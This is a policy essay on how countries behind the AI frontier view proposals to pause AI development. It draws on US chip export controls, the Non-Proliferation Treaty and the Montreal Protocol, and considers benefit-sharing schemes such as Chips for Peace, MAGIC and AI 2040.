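### India, Africa, Brazil and Britain

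Other countries behind the frontier agree that a few companies should not control AI, but they differ on what they want from the companies and governments that control it.

India wants access to AI and an AI industry of its own. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit and has since changed its subject as well as its name. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that focused on spreading AI's benefits and the resources needed to build it. The declaration did not call for slowing AI development. The Indian government subsidises startups' and researchers' use of tens of thousands of AI chips, and pays Indian companies to train models that work in Indian languages.

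The African Union's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, puts more weight on basic capacity, including electricity, data, skills and computing. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Brazil has a national AI plan worth about 23 billion reais, which includes a supercomputer, and is a member of China's new organisation. Like many other members, it buys from both superpowers and has no obvious reason to choose between them.

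The design of a pause matters even more for these countries than for China. A ceiling at the frontier would barely affect India or Brazil, because neither is close to training a frontier model. A worldwide freeze on new data centres would hurt them badly, because they have built almost none so far. A rule against strong open-weight models would also hurt them, because their developers start from those models. Their complaint that a pause would keep them behind is therefore strong against a freeze but weak, for at least the next few years, against a ceiling.

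Britain mostly wants protection. It has a strong AI laboratory in London, but Google owns it. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI was approaching a point at which it could improve itself without human direction, and proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

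- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham had a recent example of the danger. The government suspected that attackers had used AI tools against the department that pays British pensions and benefits.

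The compact's published text contains no terms on access to models, chips or data centres. It offers other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. That expertise would help a government find out how dangerous an American or Chinese model is, but not build or obtain one. The compact is not a pause, although its first guardrail could justify one if a developer could no longer tell what its system was doing.

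The omission could be a problem for Burnham, because the G20 includes China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. All of them have asked for access or investment, but the compact so far offers them inspections. The institute is also due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, which would give Britain much influence over the rules for an industry it does not lead.

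### Chip export controls, a freeze on one follower

China has in effect been under an entry freeze since 2022, and that experience is a better test of its complaint than diplomats' statements. On 7 October that year, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. China could keep the chips it already had, while other countries could continue buying more.

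The original rule covered only chips that exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia slowed the data connection and sold China new versions, the A800 and H800, that calculated about as fast as before. The department closed this loophole in October 2023 by removing the data speed condition, so that a chip could be restricted for its calculating speed alone. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, and in December 2024 Washington also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

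In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have capped sales of AI chips to most of the world, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply, but Indian officials had seen how easily a policy aimed at China could affect India.

The controls on China then changed direction several times. Washington blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December said it would permit sales of the far stronger H200 for 25%. Beijing meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. It also responded to American tariffs by limiting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets and electronics.

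The restrictions on equipment slowed Chinese chipmaking but did not stop it. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone containing an advanced processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC had made the processor without the best Dutch machines, which the Netherlands had never allowed to be sold to China. Huawei now also makes AI chips, but far too few to stop China's share of the world's AI compute from falling.

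The capability gap did not widen, and in 2026 the best Chinese models were still only three to eight months behind. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The previous year's index had reported a gap of 1.7% on a public leaderboard, so although both figures are small, the gap was probably no longer narrowing on this measure.

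### Two readings of the same record

Opponents can argue that the chip controls failed at their main purpose. China lost access to the best chips for years and still nearly caught up, by using its chips more efficiently, learning from American models, renting or smuggling hardware, and giving Huawei a market that Nvidia would otherwise have had. On this reading, a freeze on a follower annoys it, helps its domestic industry and benefits the leader very little.

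Supporters can answer that nobody knows how close China would have been without the controls. Chinese laboratories had talent and a huge home market, so they might have caught up by 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. The controls also had a loophole for their first year. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its sudden fame in early 2025, on about 2,000 H800s, chips designed to exploit that loophole in the 2022 rule. Models released since then have also benefited from smuggled chips and data centres abroad, so the record is weak evidence of how a tight freeze would work.

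Both readings are partly right, because they are about different leads. The controls did a lot to preserve America's lead in chips but apparently little to preserve its lead in capability. In objecting to a pause, China's diplomats treat hardware restrictions as what keeps a country behind, yet China is the best evidence that a country short of hardware can stay close to the frontier. It is much weaker evidence that other countries could do the same. India and Brazil lack China's engineers, its chip factories and its companies' experience of training large models, so a freeze on the same terms would probably hold them back far more.

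A country also needs chips to run models for its hospitals, offices and factories, so the shortage affects more than training. Qi quotes JPMorgan as saying that China now competes "aggressively on cost, openness and distribution". Giving the weights away is a sensible strategy for companies that lack the chips to serve the whole world themselves, because customers can run the models on their own chips.

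### The opposite fear in Washington

American politicians worry that a pause would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to Qi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they build but also stressed staying ahead of China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that Trump, when asked whether the industry should slow down, replied that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way.

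So each government expects the other to gain from a pause. Both can be sincere, because they have different kinds of pause in mind. The table shows the effect of a six-month pause of each kind, assuming China starts three to eight months behind.

| Pause | Who fears it | China's position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| The United States stops alone | Johnson and Trump | Between three months ahead and two months behind |
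| Everyone stops where they are | China's diplomats | Three to eight months behind, as before |
| American companies go at half speed, and tighter controls slow China to half speed too | Ma and the Global Times | The same three to eight months of work behind |
| Both countries accept a ceiling at the American level | Neither side has discussed it much | Level, or up to two months behind |

Johnson's fear is justified for the first design, though the table probably overstates China's progress. Once Chinese developers caught up, they would have no better American models to learn from and would have to advance the frontier with about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. They might still make three months' progress in three months, but they have never had to do so at the frontier. A short American pause would carry little risk, but a year-long pause would be riskier and would also give Chinese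 companies time to win customers who wanted the newest model.

The half-speed arrangement is the most awkward for supporters of Amodei's plan. The past four years suggest that the controls would slow China by less than half. But if they worked as intended, the United States could take more time over safety and keep its whole lead without China's agreement. Americans who want to slow down safely would regard that as success. The Chinese government would see it as a standstill imposed from outside, and would have strong reason to evade the controls and little reason to negotiate.

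A joint ceiling would address most of what both sides fear. Johnson would not have to worry about China passing the United States, and China could close most or all of the gap. Each side would still have to give up something it has publicly said it wants. Trump wants to keep the lead in AI, which a ceiling would shrink, and China wants freedom to develop, which a ceiling would limit once China caught up. Either government could also suspect the other of secretly training a stronger model, and the channel they agreed on in September is for reporting incidents and has no inspectors.

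## Two treaties with terms for countries behind: nuclear weapons and ozone

China wants an equal right to develop AI, and India and Brazil want access to it. Negotiators faced similar demands when they wrote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under both treaties, countries that were behind gave up something the leaders already had in return for help, which rich countries eventually paid for under the ozone treaty but the nuclear powers mostly just promised.

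### Five countries and a date

The NPT divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so a country that first tested one later could never qualify. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb in October 1964.

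All other members promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their civilian nuclear material. The five promised not to give weapons away or help anyone else build them, but they could keep adding to their own arsenals and did not have to admit inspectors. In the terms used for AI pauses, the treaty was an entry freeze with grandfathering.

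Article IV offered the other members a right to civilian nuclear energy and "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article V offered them cheap nuclear explosions for civilian projects such as digging canals, with no charge for research. Nobody took up this offer. Article VI required all members to negotiate "in good faith" towards an early end to the arms race and towards disarmament. These three articles specify no sum of money, no number of warheads and no deadline for disarming.

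Members that dislike these terms cannot easily change them, because each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### India's refusal

India had supported a treaty in principle. In 1965 it backed a UN resolution that called for a balance of obligations between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Its diplomats argued that the final text lacked this balance, because it stopped new countries from getting the bomb while letting existing owners build more. They also objected that only countries without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections.

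India also had a security problem with China, which had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The NPT would have permanently recognised China as a nuclear power and left India without a bomb or a firm promise from any nuclear power to protect it.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968. Four countries voted against it and 21 abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France, according to the IAEA. France and China did not join until 1992. By then, joining required them to give up little, because the treaty's cutoff date allowed both to keep their weapons.

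In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device it called peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It tested weapons openly in 1998, and Pakistan did the same a few weeks later. In 2008 the United States persuaded the main exporters of nuclear technology to exempt India from their restrictions on civilian nuclear trade. India thus obtained much of what Article IV offers without signing the treaty or giving up its bombs. A smaller country without a large market and American support could not have counted on such an exemption.

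The NPT's terms were unequal, as India argued. But each country that refused to join gave its neighbours more reason to refuse, as India's refusal did for Pakistan. For most members, the treaty's main benefit was probably the assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons either, rather than the promises of the five nuclear-weapon states.

### The 1995 extension and the two promises

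The treaty's first term ran for 25 years, after which its members would decide by majority how long to extend it. This gave the countries without nuclear weapons some leverage. They could have extended it for a fixed period and made the next renewal depend on disarmament.

On 11 May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer bargain by withholding renewal. In return, those countries got stronger reviews every five years, a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and a programme of disarmament steps that included a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. The test ban opened for signature that year but has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

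The promise of peaceful help has been better kept. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and the IAEA helps many poorer countries use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. But countries usually bought their reactors, and the IAEA's aid depends on voluntary contributions. After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporters became much less willing to sell equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, which can serve both civilian and military programmes.

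The record on disarmament depends on the starting date. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, about 70,000 in 1986, and 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The fall since 1986 came mainly from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising again.

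One explanation, from *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026), is that states have repeatedly given up weapons they no longer needed, but almost never ones they still valued. Article VI did not make the five nuclear-weapon states value their weapons any less, and it included no penalty for keeping them.

The members' latest review ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, but the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) shows that the draft had already lost its strongest language on disarmament. This included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus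 Outcome* accuses the five nuclear-weapon states of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against countries without nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also partly blames the five, for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

The Washington Free Beacon argues that the treaty also failed to prevent the spread of weapons, since four more countries have acquired them. It credits American promises of protection for restraint elsewhere. Counting all four against the treaty is a little unfair, because Israel had probably built its first bomb before the treaty opened for signature, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea did join, and left in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, so nine in 2026 is a good result by comparison. American protection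 surely accounts for much of this restraint, above all in Germany, Japan and South Korea, but it does not explain South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

### Ten extra years for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. From 1989, rich countries had to cap their CFC use at its 1986 level and then reduce it.

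Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person each year could delay each step by ten years. The original text in *Article 5*, from the UN's environment programme (UNEP), lets them use more in the meantime, as long as they stay below that limit, which was about a quarter of what the average American was using.

China and India still refused to join. Both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator, and refrigerators were cheapest to make with CFCs. They argued that rich countries had done the damage and should pay for the alternatives.

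China and India had a strong bargaining position. Under the treaty's limit of 0.3 kilograms a head, China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, and India, with about 850 million, could have used 255,000. Together that is roughly half of what the world used in 1986. Outside the treaty they would have had no limit, and the chemicals in their refrigerators could have undone much of what the rich countries achieved.

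### The Multilateral Fund

In London in June 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pledged $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

The fund pays what the treaty calls incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of doing without the banned chemicals. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its machines and buy a more expensive coolant, the fund can pay for the new machines and temporarily cover the difference in coolant price. It does not pay for a factory that the owner would have built anyway. This limit kept the total cost fairly low and gave both sides a definite amount to calculate.

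Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so the donors cannot outvote the recipients.

The London negotiators also acknowledged in the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on money and technology from rich countries. A developing country that thinks it has not received enough can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the complaint. The NPT does not link the two sides' obligations in this way, so a country without nuclear weapons must keep its promise even if the five nuclear-weapon states do little or nothing to keep theirs.

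By the early 2020s, rich countries had paid more than $4 billion into the fund, and the members agreed on a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. China has been the largest recipient. Some of the money helped factories switch to hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do less harm to ozone, and the fund later had to pay to replace those as well.

Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC use by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. The delay grew from ten years to 14 because rich countries brought their own deadline forward. Every UN member has now joined the treaty, and the world has stopped using almost all the chemicals on the original list. According to *Montreal Protocol*, an encyclopaedia article, ozone should return to its 1980 level across much of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by 2066.

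The ozone treaty used trade restrictions as well as money to induce countries to join. *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), the consolidated text, includes an article that required members to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later to stop selling CFCs to them. A country that stayed out would therefore have lost suppliers and customers. China and India could have made their own CFCs, but they would have found it hard to export refrigerators that contained them.

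### What DuPont gained

The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed regulation for more than a decade after scientists first warned in 1974 that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the search around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to buy them, and it began to support an international limit on CFCs. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

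CFCs were cheap, many companies could make them, and they accounted for around 2% of DuPont's sales. The substitutes were harder to make, and patents covered some of the processes. The best known, HFC-134a, at first sold for several times the price of the CFC it replaced. So a ban moved DuPont from a low-margin business with many competitors to a market with few. Some European officials suspected that the Americans had planned this, but DuPont cut its research around 1980, which makes a long-term plan unlikely. Its British rival ICI also quickly built a plant for HFC-134a.

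The fund could help a factory in a developing country buy a substitute, but it could not force DuPont or ICI to license one cheaply. An Indian manufacturer that wanted to make HFC-134a was quoted $25 million for the technology, and eventually developed its own process.

American CFC producers also gained from the phase-out in another way. The US government gave them production permits based on what they had made in 1986, and as the permitted amount shrank, CFC prices rose. The government expected the producers' windfall to reach billions of dollars. Congress took back part of it by taxing CFCs from 1990, which also made the substitutes more competitive. Under a freeze on new data centres, the owners of existing ones would get a similar windfall, which a government could also tax.

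### Why one bargain held better

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders gave up | Nothing they already had | Nearly all CFC use by 1996, 14 years before developing countries |
| Help for those behind | Promised, without amounts | More than $4 billion through a shared fund |
| What those behind could withhold | Their membership and, until 1995, the treaty's renewal | Their membership, and with it a large future source of CFCs |
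| How members check compliance | Inspections in countries without weapons | National reports, trade licences and measurements of the air |

Rich countries gave up CFCs because companies like DuPont could sell substitutes, which fits what Williams says about weapons. They paid poorer countries to give them up too, because growing use of CFCs in China and India would have harmed everyone, including Americans and Europeans. An Indian bomb threatened fewer people, and the five recognized nuclear powers had other ways to deal with it, such as export restrictions and alliances.

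The ozone treaty was also easier to check from a distance, because cheating could be detected without access to factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where foam factories had been using CFC-11 illegally. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

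Early nuclear negotiations showed how much depends on access for inspectors. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban in early 1963 differed only in the number of inspections allowed each year on Soviet soil. Washington wanted about seven, and Moscow would accept three. That summer they settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and they went on testing underground.

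### Mallaby's nuclear treaty for AI

In August 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the world needs "an AI equivalent to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty". He had been developing the idea since a visit to China in March.

Mallaby would rely mainly on deterrence, as in the Cold War, to keep the United States and China from using AI against each other. He thinks it more likely that criminals or terrorists will obtain a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, because someone could release one with open weights. He told The Wire China in May that Washington and Beijing should therefore agree to review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and to keep dangerous ones closed.

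Laboratories could go on training under this proposal, so it is not a pause. But it would divide the world into countries that hold the most capable models and countries that may only use them, as the NPT did with nuclear weapons. China would be in the first group, as it is under the NPT. Mallaby would consider loosening American chip controls to get China's agreement, and says that afterwards "everybody else would have to sign up", since no other country can build advanced AI independently.

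Mallaby does offer other countries something. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a conversation from June, he proposes that a country with a responsible AI safety institute should get its own kill switch, the power to shut off a model that its businesses use. That power now lies in the United States. His example is Anthropic, which cut off every user of Mythos that month after the government objected to foreigners having it. A European chemical company might reasonably fear being cut off in the same way.

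A local kill switch would be worth having if Washington gave up its own. If both governments kept one, two officials could shut down the European company's software. Somebody would also have to decide which institutes count as responsible. If the United States decided, the offer would be about as dependable as Article IV. The Multilateral Fund's divided committee would be a better model for making that decision.

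### Who would give something up

American laboratories already keep their best models closed, so Mallaby's agreement would require little of them beyond government reviews. It would mostly burden Chinese developers that release open weights and everyone abroad who builds products on those models. Sellers of closed models would be in much the same position as DuPont in 1988, since the rule would remove a cheap competing product just as they had a more expensive one ready. The rule could still be justified, as limits on CFCs were even though DuPont profited from them, but the sellers' advantage gives India and Brazil a reason to ask for something in return.

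A pause on frontier models would demand more of the leaders than the ozone treaty did. DuPont could sell HFC-134a instead of CFCs, but nobody has a safe substitute for a more capable AI model. The leaders would therefore be giving up something they still value, and Williams finds that states almost never do this.

The fund's method would also be hard to copy. An accountant can work out what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, but not what a country loses by going without a better AI model. Proposals to share AI under a pause would need another way to set the amount, and the amounts would probably be larger. At 2025 prices, the $4 billion that rich countries paid over three decades would buy about 130,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, fewer than some data centres contain.

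### What China and India could withhold now

China has the kind of leverage over AI that it had over ozone in 1990. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If China does not restrain its developers, restraint elsewhere will only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Montreal's negotiators combined trade restrictions with money and extra time, and there is little reason to think threats alone would have brought China in.

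Mallaby is probably right that other countries could not hold out for long. He points out that even the Netherlands, home of the chipmaking equipment company ASML, gave in to American pressure over exports to China, and he expects AI to concentrate power in Washington and Beijing. India could refuse to sign, but it could not threaten anyone with a frontier model of its own. Its best leverage is what worked in 2008, a market that American companies want.

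That weakness may not last. MIRI's draft AI treaty uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continues, a model that only two countries can afford to train today will need less than one-two-hundredth as much computing in five years. Many more countries could then build one, and each would have something to withhold. The United States and China could therefore get other countries to sign for fewer concessions now than later, provided the terms were ones those countries would still accept once they could build such a model themselves.

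### What inspectors could find

Inspectors could check large data centres roughly as they check nuclear plants, but copying model weights releases nothing into the air that a foreign laboratory could measure. The Washington Free Beacon argues that it is already too late, because Chinese hackers have used an open-weight model to attack Taiwanese government websites. An agreement could not recall that model, but it could still cover more dangerous, unreleased models.

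Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, raised a different difficulty with Mallaby. A civilian reactor looks unlike a bomb, but the same AI model can repair software or attack it, so it would be hard to define what a treaty forbids. The difference is smaller than Goldsmith suggests, since the plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor, though inspectors can at least weigh plutonium. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), which draws on the history of nuclear verification, also treats definitions as tedious but critical, and recommends doing the technical work before a political opening appears.

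An AI treaty is further complicated because companies own the frontier models, whereas governments controlled the weapons that the NPT covered. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules. A treaty would have to bind these companies through national law, as the Montreal Protocol bound DuPont. It would also need their technical help, which DuPont gave much more readily once it had a substitute to sell.

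## Proposals to pair an AI pause with sharing or catch-up terms

The ozone fund's method would be hard to copy for AI, but researchers have proposed other ways for the leaders to compensate countries that accept limits. A few of these proposals include a pause.

### What the leaders could share

Leaders could share access to finished AI systems, part of the money that AI earns, or the means of building AI, such as chips, data and skilled staff. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, discuss all of these options and note that leading countries could reserve them for governments that join a safety agreement. Cheaper access would matter most in poor countries, where a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in January 2025. But it would not help the third of the world's people who had no reliable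 internet.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain between states. Members would hold their most advanced AI to common safety standards and keep dangerous systems, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-members. In return, the countries that gain most from AI would have to help those that gain least. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. A member that broke the rules could lose its supply of advanced chips and models. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, does not specify how much help recipients would get, and the plan would regulate AI development without pausing it.

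Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a pause on training models with more than 10²⁴ operations everywhere except at a single international laboratory. (MIRI's draft treaty later used the same limit.) Every member country would get the laboratory's results, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries, which cost little to copy. If the laboratory could make more general systems safe, members would later share the profits from those too. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips.

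Any country could join the consortium, but Hausenloy and colleagues want background checks, isolated computers and a small group of selected researchers, so most members would receive discoveries without learning how to build the systems behind them. The leading American companies would lose even more, because the consortium would take over the research that keeps them ahead. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Miotti also worked on, similarly combines an international laboratory with a ban on competitors, and aims to keep the world safe for at least 20 years.

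The newest proposal, from July 2026, is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. Companies could keep training models up to a ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising it for some years, at about the level of the best human minds. Everyone in the world could use the resulting models.

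The deal would benefit China, which is behind, by enforcing a tie. Laboratories would also have to publish their research, so trailing developers could learn from it. Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but no real vote. Alexander says including them is not strictly necessary and calls it "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario".

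### How large a share would be enough

A simple bargaining example helps to show when such a deal is possible. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate.

Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of winning a race to advanced AI and a follower has a 20% chance. The winner takes all the benefits, which are worth 1. Racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and pausing lowers that chance to 5%.

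In a race, the follower can expect 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the leader 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With a pause, they can expect 0.95 between them. If s is the follower's share, the follower gains by joining when

0.95 × s ≥ 0.16, so s must be at least about 17%

and the leader gains when

0.95 × (1 − s) ≥ 0.64, so s can be at most about 33%.

Any share between 17% and 33% leaves both better off. If the pause did not reduce the danger, the range would shrink to 20%, the follower's chance of winning. The two can therefore strike a bargain only because the pause adds safety, which raises their combined expected payoff by 0.15.

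A country with a 1% chance of winning would settle for less than 1% of the benefits. Hard bargaining would therefore do little for most of the countries that Chips for Peace is meant to help, and Alexander can treat their share as a gesture.

The two sides also have to agree roughly on the odds. If the follower believes its chance is 40% while the leader still thinks it is 20%, the follower will want at least 34%, slightly more than the leader will give. Such a disagreement could easily arise with China. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, doubts that China will fall further behind, or that it would believe so if it did. It points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The example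 supports that reply if both governments see the change. When both put the follower's chance at 40%, the range rises to between 34% and 49% but is no wider than before.

Friedman raises a more serious objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The terms most likely to attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject: access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. The example assumes that each side cares only about how much it gets. A government that also wants to stay well ahead of its rival, as Trump says he does, counts each concession both as its own loss and as its rival's gain. The bargaining range could then disappear even though the pause makes both countries safer.

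### Promises to a country that has already stopped

A follower that closes its laboratories in return for later payments loses its bargaining power before it gets the money. Rich countries' record on aid would not reassure it. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income, according to Dennis and colleagues. Companies may not keep their promises to share profits either. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns and promised any excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop that arrangement.

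A follower that doubts it will receive its promised share will demand a larger one. In the example, a follower that sees only a 40% chance of receiving its share would need to be promised 42%, which the leader would never offer. A deal becomes possible only when the follower thinks it is more likely than not to receive its share.

Payment in advance is the most direct answer to a follower's doubts. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests putting valuable resources in escrow with a third party, so that a country that breaks the agreement loses them. If half of the follower's share were in escrow, the same doubtful follower would accept a 24% share. Most of AI's benefits do not exist yet, so the leader would have to deposit something else. Stock in AI companies would work, because it exists now and would gain value if AI succeeded. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would buy such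 stock and pay the dividends abroad.

Companies could also make binding promises to share large profits before they earn them. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, an AI company would commit to giving away part of its profits above some very high level. Such a promise costs little while the profits are hypothetical, though shareholders may fight it once the profits are real.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* also recommends small steps that either side can reverse. For example, China might halt some of its frontier work but keep the staff and equipment to restart if the United States broke its word. All these methods could fail if the leader built AI so powerful that it no longer feared sanctions or losing a deposit. That danger is greatest in a deal that lets the leader move further ahead in exchange for a promise to share. If a pause binds both sides, the leader doesn't get such a system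 while the pause lasts, so the follower is most at risk when development resumes.

The AI Futures Project's plan relies on threats instead of deposits. Each government could destroy the other's AI chips if it was prepared to lose its own. One objection in the critique of the plan is that a government could use this power in a dispute unrelated to AI, and that the country whose economy depended less on AI would risk less by using it. The plan also has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one of its scenes, an American president and Xi yell at each other over the phone about a new training method. The author who replied thought this was still better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one.

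### Access that the leader can withdraw

Sharing AI can also spread the danger the pause is supposed to limit. Someone could misuse a shared model, or a follower could use shared chips to restart the race. O'Keefe worries that a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received.

The usual proposal is to share access to a model without sharing its weights. People in the follower country would send requests to a model that stayed on the leader's computers, so the leader could watch for misuse and cut off anyone who broke the rules. The leader could also offer older models, specialised models for medicine or farming, or computing that can run models but not train them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some leading countries may want to share access because it would win their companies more of the world market. This makes a promise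 of access more believable than a promise of cash, since the leader has its own reasons to keep it.

A leader that can withdraw access to a model for safety reasons can also withdraw it to get its way in a trade dispute. Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of Mythos from every user showed how quickly customers can lose a model. If the leader shares the weights instead, the recipient can keep them whatever happens, but so can anyone who steals them. No technical arrangement can fully guarantee the recipient's access and also leave the leader fully able to revoke it. A panel on which both sides vote, like the ozone fund's committee, would at least stop the leader from deciding alone when to revoke access.

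Money already paid avoids most of this problem. The leader can't take it back, and it transfers no dangerous capability, although a government could spend it on chips. Shared technology also strengthens the follower's position in the next negotiation. If sharing raised the follower's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, the follower's minimum share would rise from 17% to 25%. A leader therefore has a selfish reason as well as a safety reason to prefer paying in cash.

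### An industry of one's own

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers should build frontier AI together, as European countries built Airbus, before they become too dependent on the United States and China. Cash would not give them engineers, suppliers or companies that can build the next technology. They have little time, because American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion. A pause that began before they had started would leave them buying AI from the two leaders instead of building their own.

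Dennis and colleagues add that sharing can make dependence worse. A provider might forbid recipients to develop competing models or require them to use its cloud services. If the provider later stopped sharing, the recipient would be worse off than a country that had never relied on it.

A joint laboratory on the MAGIC design could employ the best researchers from countries that had given up their own projects, but it would not help those countries build an industry. Its staff would sign agreements not to do similar work after leaving, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets.

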